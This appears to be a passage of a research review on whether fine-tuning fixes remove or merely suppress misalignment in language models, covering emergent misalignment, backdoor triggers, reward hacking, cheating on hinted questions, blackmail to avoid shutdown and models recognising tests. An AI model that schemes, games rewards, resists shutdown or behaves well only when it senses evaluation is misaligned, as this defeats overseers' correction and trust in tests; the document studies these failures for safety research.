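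Lee and colleagues studied abilities, such as understanding Korean, and it is easy to train a small model without any Korean. It may be harder to find a model that has never had any tendency to cheat. Before He, Jiang and colleagues planted any fault in their two ordinary models, the models already switched to a wrong answer suggested in the prompt on 20% and 26% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. By comparing a repaired model with one like these, a developer could show that it is no more prone to cheat than an ordinary model, but that may not be good enough.

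A more practical objection is that reliable suppression may be enough. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may need the model to be honest without caring why it is. Shankar and colleagues similarly consider suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but they call for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors.

For a propensity, this objection is convincing when the developer controls the weights, the range of uses is narrow, and a single failure would do little harm. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent, because users will put it in situations the developer did not think to include in *U*. It also fails if the developer plans to build its next model on the repaired one, since further training could bring the behavior back. In both cases, "reliable" has to mean reliable beyond the tested prompts, and often after more training, which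 is most of what removal requires.

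## Experiments on fine-tuning as a fix

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. The triggered behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and adversarial training.

Researchers have since tried fine-tuning on other faults, including unintended ones. Their results differ, in large part because the studies tested different things after the fix. A few minutes of training seems to cure one model, while another still misbehaves after training on 10,000 good examples.

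### Retraining on correct examples

Many of these experiments use *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to realign a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way. They fine-tuned it again, either on secure code or on correct health advice, then asked it 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

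Secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer, in 35 training steps of four examples each. Health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps, although it had nothing to do with the original fault. (Thirty-five steps of four make 140 examples. The paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

Such a small amount of training probably didn't teach the model good conduct from scratch. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can partly interpret. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Training on insecure code may therefore have mainly made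 the model more likely to play a character it had already learned from its pretraining data. If so, the correct examples may only have made that less likely.

The fix was also less complete on a broader set of tests than on the 44 questions. Some misaligned behaviors hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another domain mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment, while data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training. They don't claim that light fine-tuning would work on other kinds of misaligned behavior.

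### Cues from the original training

Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with much more data and a different test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. They asked the repaired model eight standard questions, with and without a system prompt that told it to write its answer inside a Python template. The template is harmless, but it resembles the coding tasks in the insecure-code training.

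After training on 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none.

The researchers trained three copies of the model and sampled 100 answers to each question, for a total of 2,400 answers in each condition. A rate of 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could easily be four or forty, so the experiment is better evidence that some misalignment remained than of how much.

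#### Mixing good data with bad

Much more misalignment remained when the researchers trained on the chat examples and the insecure code together. This setup is closer to what happens when a few bad examples get into a large training set by accident.

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
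| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A developer who used only the standard questions would have seen little difference between a mostly clean dataset and a mostly bad one.

The order of training seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was over 50 times as high when good examples were mixed with insecure code as when they came afterwards, even though insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture. The comparison is loose because the datasets differed in size, but it suggests that adding good data to a contaminated training run works much less well than fine-tuning on good data later.

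Dubiński and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by learning to behave badly in contexts that resemble the examples. Training on good chat data counters the general change, because a model that is malicious everywhere can't match the good answers. It does less to counter the contextual change, because a model that is malicious only around code can match both sets of examples.

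Their experiment with poisonous fish recipes shows that this also happens when the good and bad examples are nearly alike. With 20% poisonous recipes in the mixture, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Ordinary question | Misaligned | Version with a sea or fish cue | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | The same, in the maritime industry | 4.3% |
| Bored on a road trip | 0% | Bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
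| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | Historical guests for a seafood dinner party | 1.4% |

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A tester who saw only its ordinary scores would have had no reason to ask about fishing.

A model's internal activity may give earlier warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the internal pattern linked to questionable characters became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code in the training data was enough to produce misaligned answers under the coding prompt. The two studies used different mixtures and tests, but together they suggest that the internal change was a real warning sign.

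#### Narrow faults and general safety data

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that general safety data will cover a cue the developer doesn't know. They fine-tuned four small models on advice that was good in its own setting, such as telling scientists to keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice where it was harmful, for instance about the private data of an app's users. Across the four models, the rate of misaligned answers on privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

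Adding general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably reduce these rates, even with four safety examples for every original one, but adding good answers about privacy did. The researchers mixed in the safety data during the original training, so they didn't test whether adding it later would repair the model.

This result is compatible with the finding that health advice can fix a model trained on insecure code, because that model had become malicious in general and examples of good conduct in almost any field counteracted the fault. The privacy fault was narrow, and the models otherwise still behaved well, so general examples of good behavior had little to correct. A developer therefore needs to know how far a fault extends before choosing data to fix it.

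### Reward hacking in production training

Poisonous fish recipes are an artificial way to misalign a model. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) comes closer to what developers do. Its models learned to *reward hack* in a production reinforcement learning setting, which means they got high reward by cheating instead of doing the task. This led to broader misalignment.

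The researchers then gave the models the usual safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary by Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. The cue for misalignment here was agentic work, which is much more ordinary than a Python template, and companies increasingly use models for such work.

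MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which changes the original training instead of repairing the model afterwards. The developer adds a statement to the training prompts that permits the unwanted behavior, such as telling the model that it may hack the reward. The model might still cheat during training, but cheating no longer implies that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

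Inoculation can create new cues for the behavior it is meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which 90 answers match facts about Hitler, such as his favourite composer. GPT-4.1 trained on this data without inoculation said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to questions that used the dataset's unusual formatting. The researchers trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these copies gave the name in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt. Some copies gave the name even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

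Inoculation may be safer in Anthropic's training because its models reason before answering and probably learn from answers they wrote themselves. Dubiński and colleagues tried to imitate each feature using a dataset of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 3.1% after training on answers that included their reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. Neither change eliminated the misalignment, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

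### Suppression that lasts

A developer also needs to know whether a fix will survive the next round of training. He, Jiang and colleagues planted cheating in two ordinary models and compared fixes on how well each stopped the behavior immediately, how well it lasted through further training, and how much of the model's ability remained.

Their main model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. They trained it on 2,000 questions, most of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had chosen that answer or code that appeared to come from an automatic grader. In its written reasoning, the model identifies the hint, chooses to follow it, and then continues as if solving the problem honestly.

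The researchers measured how often the model switches to the planted wrong answer when given the hint, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. The training raised this *exploit rate* from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters and published weights.

The researchers then tried to fix the model with 1,000 new questions that also contained misleading hints. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked answers that ignored the hint and reached the right result. Another method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

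#### How PEARL works

GRPO becomes less effective once the fix is partly working. If all the answers in a group are honest, none scores higher than the others, so the model learns nothing from them. The model also gets little practice at recovering once it has started to cheat.

He and colleagues' method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), provides this practice by starting the model partway through a bad answer:

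1. The faulty model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers save the answers that cheat.
2. The model may first have a short round of supervised fine-tuning, although PEARL can work without it.
3. For each question, the software prepares several starting points. One is the question alone. The others add the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut off at a random place.
4. The model being repaired writes several continuations from each starting point.
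5. A continuation scores +1 if it reaches the right answer and −1 if it gives the planted wrong one. The software discards other wrong answers.
6. Training compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point, then adjusts the weights to favor the better ones.

The comparison in the last step uses the formula *A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is a continuation's score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. The software also limits extreme values. If two honest continuations score +1 and two cheating ones score −1, then *μ* is 0 and *σ* is 1, so *A* is +1 for the honest ones and −1 for the cheating ones. If all four score +1, *σ* is 0 and the software skips the group.

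Suppose a saved answer opens with a statement that the model has noticed the hint and will follow it. The model has to continue from there, and will probably cheat in some continuations and recover in others. Training can then compare the two, even if the model nearly always answers honestly when given only the question. The weight update counts only the words the model added, so the model isn't trained to write the bad opening.

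#### Results immediately after the fix and later

The table gives the exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B after each method. *Prefix-SFT* is supervised fine-tuning that also starts from bad openings but teaches the model a fixed recovery instead of letting it try several. The last three columns show the rate after further training, either on the original cheating data or on ordinary reasoning problems.

| Method | Immediately after the fix | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
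| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All four methods brought the rate well below the original model's 26.1%, so they did more than undo the planted fault. They also restored the accuracy the model had lost when it learned to cheat. Without hints, it answered 57.5% of questions correctly before any of this training, 45.5% after learning to cheat, 57.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 58.7% after PEARL.

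The last column is probably the most relevant to a developer, because few would knowingly train a repaired model on cheating again. The exploit rate in that column roughly doubled for every method, even though the reasoning problems had nothing to do with hints. A developer who used supervised fine-tuning could have approved the model at an exploit rate of 5.9%, trained it to reason better, and released it at 11.1% without adding any examples of cheating.

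Prefix-SFT helps explain why PEARL did better. It used the same bad openings, but its effects lasted no longer than those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so training on the openings isn't enough. The benefit seems to come from letting the model try its own ways of recovering from them.

#### Where plain fine-tuning lasted longer

PEARL's advantage didn't hold in every test. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000, supervised fine-tuning had a much lower rate. He and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which dealt directly with the hints. Further training on reasoning problems raised the exploit rate from 3.9% to 4.5% after supervised fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% after PEARL. PEARL's rate rose more but was still slightly lower at the end.

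The smaller model's results also show why a low exploit rate needs checking against ability. *Gradient-ascent unlearning*, which trains the model to make the cheating answers less likely, gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate of any method, at 0.6%. But the model then gave correct answers to only 0.7% of questions with hints, so the exploit rate fell mostly because the model had stopped giving useful answers. GRPO alone left the exploit rate at 74.8%, slightly higher than before the attempted fix, and the model lost much of its accuracy.

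#### A fault without a known cue

He and colleagues also made GPT-OSS-20B emergently misaligned by training it on insecure code. Because there was no particular cue to train against, they used 500 general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.83%. PEARL, preceded by a short round of supervised fine-tuning, reduced it to 1.02%.

They then trained the repaired models on insecure code again, and did the same to a copy of the original model that had never been misaligned.

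| Model | Before the new insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Repaired with supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Repaired with GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| Repaired with PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The original model became misaligned faster than any of the three repaired ones. Lee and colleagues found the reverse for unwanted abilities, which repaired models relearned faster. However, only the repaired models had received extra safety training. A fairer comparison would first give the original model the same 500 safety examples.

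The table also exaggerates PEARL's advantage over other reinforcement learning. Its GRPO model first had a round of supervised fine-tuning, which seems to have made the result worse. Without that round, 0.25% of answers were still misaligned after GRPO, compared with 0.13% after PEARL. PEARL also generates up to three times as many continuations as ordinary GRPO. When He and colleagues gave both methods the same number of continuations, the misalignment rates after 18,000 insecure-code examples were 1.50% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. PEARL still did better, but a developer without it could get most of the benefit from well-run GRPO.

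A more basic limit of the cheating experiment is that the hints in training and testing came from the same four types, such as claims of authority and fake grader code. A low exploit rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to a new kind of hint, for example a colleague's casual remark. PEARL also needs a way to recognize bad answers automatically, which is easy when the planted answer is (E) and harder when the fault is subtle manipulation.

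### Training against a test and training on reasons

Most results so far come from models that researchers deliberately made misaligned. Developers have also tried to change tendencies that their own models developed in ordinary training.

#### Rules against covert action

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to consider written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

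The tests differed from the training, so the model can't have achieved this large fall just by memorizing the right answers. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Further red-teaming also found misbehavior in a model that they had trained to pursue a hidden goal before the anti-scheming training.

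#### Anthropic's staged dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix *agentic misalignment* in Claude. In fictional scenarios, some models took drastic actions to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Anthropic directly compared training on cases that resemble a test with training on something broader.

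The researchers first looked for the cause of the misaligned behavior. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They believe that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name.

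The researchers then tested several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehavior in three types of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Rate of misbehavior |
| --- | --- |
| None of the new data | 22% |
| About 10,000 test-like dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | About 3% |
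| Nearly three times as much of the same data | About 1% |
| A much smaller set in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of a model resisting temptation had little effect on whether Claude resisted very similar temptations. The answers with explanations worked much better. To produce them, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed it before training.

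Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misalignment in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be an example. Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. A clean score for Sonnet 4.5 was also doubtful because the model had recognized that it was being tested, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

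Fine-tuning on the advice data gave better results in both the audits and the test. In these examples, a user wants to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools. Because the examples are so unlike the test, the low rate of misbehavior is better evidence of a general change than the same rate would be after training on dilemmas similar to those in the test.

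#### What "teaching why" changed

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than showing the behavior alone. Their results support this, but the way they made the advice data makes it harder to tell why. After drafting each answer, they had Claude rewrite it using the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no new data. The improvement from rewriting could come from better reasons, closer agreement with the constitution, or just better writing. Comparing answers of equal quality with and without the reasons could separate these effects.

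The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with smaller models, the benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the models less harmful, so it was a much easier test of durability than training on unrelated tasks or on cheating would have been.

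*Model Spec Midtraining* offers more evidence that a model's earlier training affects what it learns from fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model specification, a text similar in purpose to a constitution, and then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had learned about. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a fine-tuning fix from its examples alone.

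Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is the judgment of someone who leads related research at the company, not a measured rate. It needn't contradict the advice experiment, since one method can generalize well while most don't. But the update came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so Anthropic evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved.

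### Which grade of fix each experiment tested

Each result is graded on whether the fix worked on the tested prompts, in other situations, and after further training. A dash means the result isn't relevant to that grade.

| Fix | On the tested prompts | In other situations | After further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure code or health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 0.1% or 0.5% misaligned | Some bad behavior remained on broader tests | — |
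| 10,000 good chat examples (Dubiński and colleagues) | Almost none | 0.41% with a coding prompt | — |
| Chat-based safety training after reward hacking (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | None in chat-like tests | Up to 70% of the effect remained in some agent tests | — |
| Rules against covert action (OpenAI and Apollo Research) | — | 13% fell to 0.4%, perhaps partly through evaluation awareness | — |
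| Supervised fine-tuning against cheating (He and colleagues) | 5.9% | — | 11.1% after reasoning problems, 35.5% after cheating examples |
| PEARL against cheating (He and colleagues) | 2.0% | — | 4.1% and 21.8% |
| Test-like dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | 22% fell to between 15% and 1% | No improvement in separate audits | — |
| Advice about dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | — | About 1% in the staged scenarios, and better results in separate audits | — |
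| Constitution documents and stories (Kutasov and colleagues) | — | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | The benefit of the documents lasted through more safety training |

Nearly every fix did well on prompts similar to its training data. Results in other situations are more varied, and none of them covers everything a model would encounter in use. A developer who wanted evidence that a fix had removed the misalignment would also need to test it in new situations after further training. He et al. come closest to this for emergent misalignment. They tested the PEARL model on 48 additional questions that played no part in the repair. After further training on 18,000 new insecure-code examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 2.0% of these questions. But the questions didn't include the kind of coding cues that exposed the remaining misalignment in GPT-4o.

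The table has no column for mechanism because there is so little evidence on it. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern that affects misaligned behavior, which researchers can measure before and after a repair.

### From model organisms to frontier models

Small models may not develop the fault researchers want to study. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tried to produce emergent misalignment in 12 open-weight models using insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had over 200 billion parameters. Larger models in the study tended to be more susceptible (correlation 0.67). A repair that works on a small model may therefore have been tested on a fault that was easier to fix.

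Model size isn't the only factor in whether emergent misalignment appears. He et al. did produce it in a model with 20 billion parameters. They updated the model's weights after every 32 examples, while Schreiber and Goldstein updated theirs after every 128, so the 20-billion-parameter model went through many more training steps. This fits with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the misalignment usually appears late, after the model has mostly learned to write insecure code. By stopping early, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Training choices might also affect how easily a fix works.

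Planted faults are also easier to work on. He and colleagues had thousands of examples of their planted fault and could detect it automatically, while a developer with a frontier model (one of the most capable available) may have only a few transcripts and a guess about the cause. The frontier model's fault may also have developed over months of training on many tasks, leaving it more entangled with useful abilities. That could make it harder to remove, although there is little direct evidence either way.

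The rates from model organisms therefore aren't reliable estimates for other models. An exploit rate of 5.9% in GPT-OSS-20B doesn't predict the rate the same method would produce in a much larger model, and the ranking of methods may also change, as it did between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

The warnings from these experiments carry over to other models better than the measured rates do. One model that scores well on standard tests but still has the fault is enough to show that such scores don't prove the fault is gone. The larger studies also found similar failures without planting a cue. In one, a model given safety training on chat was still misaligned in agent tasks. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on staged dilemmas and still misbehaved in other situations.

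## Retesting after the fix

None of the financial frameworks requires testers to attack a bank again after each repair. The ECB leaves any follow-up on a TIBER-EU remediation plan to supervisors, and the European Commission's *Article 13 Remediation plan* (2025) doesn't list a retest among the plan's contents. *Closure phase*, a copy of an earlier TIBER-EU text, has the bank include follow-up testing in its plan, but the ECB's current list of contents leaves this out. Full tests are usually three years apart, though the ECB can change that interval for the large banks it supervises (ECB, 2025).

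Banks in the EU do have a more general duty to check their repairs. The European Union's *Article 24 General requirements for the performance of digital operational resilience testing* (2022), part of DORA, requires every financial firm except the smallest to have its own methods for confirming that it has fully dealt with the weaknesses its tests reveal. At least once a year, the firm must also test all systems that support critical functions. The testers must be independent but can be the firm's own staff. The firm chooses how to validate its fixes, so a bank could repeat the original attack or simply inspect the new settings.

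CBEST also relies on follow-up by the regulator. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* encourages "follow-up testing", but the term refers to testing attack routes that the testers noticed and couldn't try because they were out of scope.

The Bank of England gives more useful advice in its 2025 thematic report, though as good practice and not as a new requirement. It suggests that firms decide early how they will measure whether a finding is closed. It also says that, after staff put fixes in place, firms should assess whether the fixes work in operation and reduce the firm's exposure. The Bank strongly encourages firms to hire a different testing company for their next CBEST assessment. A new company may find routes that the old one missed, but it has less reason to repeat the attack that worked last time.

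Both suggestions about closure suit AI models well. A developer that hasn't set a limit beforehand can easily persuade itself that one falsified test in 200 runs is acceptable. And because nobody can confirm a fine-tuning fix by inspection, a developer depends much more on the retest than a bank does.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a repaired model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in a replay, provided the runs are independent. Testers who see no misbehavior want to know how large *p* could still be. By convention, they rule out any value that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so they solve

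(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 200 clean runs, the rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 1.5%. The invented coding agent falsified a test in 12% of runs before its fix, and 24 clean runs would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. But the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the new rate is below 1 in 10,000.

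Testers can easily miss a rare fault. After Dubiński and colleagues repaired GPT-4o with good chat examples, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt contained a coding cue. By the same formula, testers would need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0041), or about 730 answers, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. With 100 answers, they would have a 66% chance of seeing none.

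Those 730 prompts must all contain the right cue. If only one prompt in 100 did, and the model never misbehaved without it, the testers would need about 73,000 answers. The result also depends on which questions they ask. With the coding cue, the repaired model showed substantial misalignment on only two of the eight standard questions. If those two accounted for the whole 0.41%, the misalignment rate on them would be about 1.6%, and testers who asked only the other six would find no misalignment however many answers they collected.

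Published results can also rest on small numbers. He et al. measured cheating on 200 questions but counted only those the model could answer without a hint. For GPT-OSS-20B repaired with their method, PEARL, about 117 questions remained. The reported exploit rate of 2.0% therefore corresponds to two or three questions in each training run, and the true rate on similar questions could plausibly be twice as high.

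A developer that tries several fixes is also more likely to see one pass by luck. If it tests six candidates 100 times each, and each still misbehaves 1% of the time, any one candidate has a 37% chance of a clean result. The chance that at least one of the six gets a clean result is about 94%.

### What a pass is worth after training on the test

More runs don't help much if the model has already trained on the scenarios. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that its fix removed a propensity or only suppressed it. For simplicity, assume that a model without the propensity always passes the retest. If the developer used the retest's scenarios in training, a model with a merely suppressed propensity might pass 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of removal after a pass is

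0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

The retest has raised the developer's confidence by only three percentage points. If the scenarios had been held back, and a suppressed model would pass them only 30% of the time instead of 90%, a pass would raise the chance of removal to 77%.

These pass rates are invented, and a developer would struggle to estimate them for a real model. The result also depends on the developer's starting estimate. A developer that put the chance of removal at 10% beforehand would raise it only to 27% after the model passed the held-back test. A developer that started at 50% would reach 97% after the model passed three such tests, but only if the three results would be independent for a model whose behavior was merely suppressed. They may well not be, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next.

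MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses similar arithmetic to compare training a model to pass a test with saving the test for the end. In the example, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass.

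If the developer adds the test to the training objective, training will probably produce that tiny change, and a model that passes will have about the same 10% chance of being aligned as before. If the developer instead runs the test only at the end, discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance, because a pass multiplies the starting odds of 10 to 90 by nine. The developer would discard between four and five models on average before one passed.

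MacDermott compares this to wanting to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works fairly well, unless a poster has announced the sentence beforehand, because then anyone can look up the translation.

If a fix fails its retest and the developer fine-tunes the model on the failed scenarios, a later pass on those scenarios is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. The test keeps most of its value if the developer instead returns to the model as it was before the fix and tries a different method.

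The advantage can still be small. In a less favorable case MacDermott considers, 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. A commenter adds that ideas may succeed or fail together, and if none works, testing can't select a good one. Developers also use earlier scores to choose their next idea, which causes some overfitting, although MacDermott thinks this is far less of a problem in practice than training on the test.

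*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues against a strict rule because some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing. It adds that the measures a developer leaves out of training determine how well the developer can measure alignment afterwards. A developer with several good sets of scenarios for a finding can train on some and keep the rest for retesting, but a developer with only one has to choose between the two uses.

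### Models that recognize a test

Even a held-back scenario is a poor test if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model with a suppressed propensity recognizes every test and behaves well in it. A model without the propensity would also pass every time, so a pass is no evidence that the fix removed the propensity.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. The researchers gave finished transcripts to a separate instance of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

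| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Reruns of real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

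The first column of percentages measures the model's ability to recognize a test, which it may not use unless someone asks. The gap between the first and second columns shows that a model can have this ability even when testers find few remarks about tests in its reasoning. In the reward hacking tests, GPT-5.2 could identify every transcript as a test, but it mentioned being in an alignment test only 1.2% of the time.

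Many of the giveaways were simple ones that testers can remove, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Real conversations also produced some false positives, mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In January 2026, Apollo Research tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model's awareness of being tested was so strong that Apollo gave it as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

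Training a model on test-like scenarios to fix misbehavior may also teach it to recognize tests. Testers should therefore measure how often the model recognizes tests and how often it misbehaves, both before and after the fix. If misbehavior fell from 12% to 1% while recognition rose from 40% to 95%, the model might mainly have learned to behave when it recognizes a test.

### Retests that can reveal more

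#### New scenarios and old cues

Scenarios that the training staff have never seen can reveal a fix that is too narrow, but only if testers look at the result for each scenario as well as the average. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good chat data, the average rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some questions, though, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained extra copies of the model and found that this pattern wasn't due to chance.

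If testers know which data caused the fault, they can also put cues from that data into otherwise ordinary prompts. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a dataset that earlier researchers had used as a harmless control. In it, users explicitly ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note that the user was preparing material for a class and had a legitimate purpose, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%.

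Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero when given the same reworded questions. Without that comparison, the note alone might have explained the effect. The effect also depended on the model, as GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

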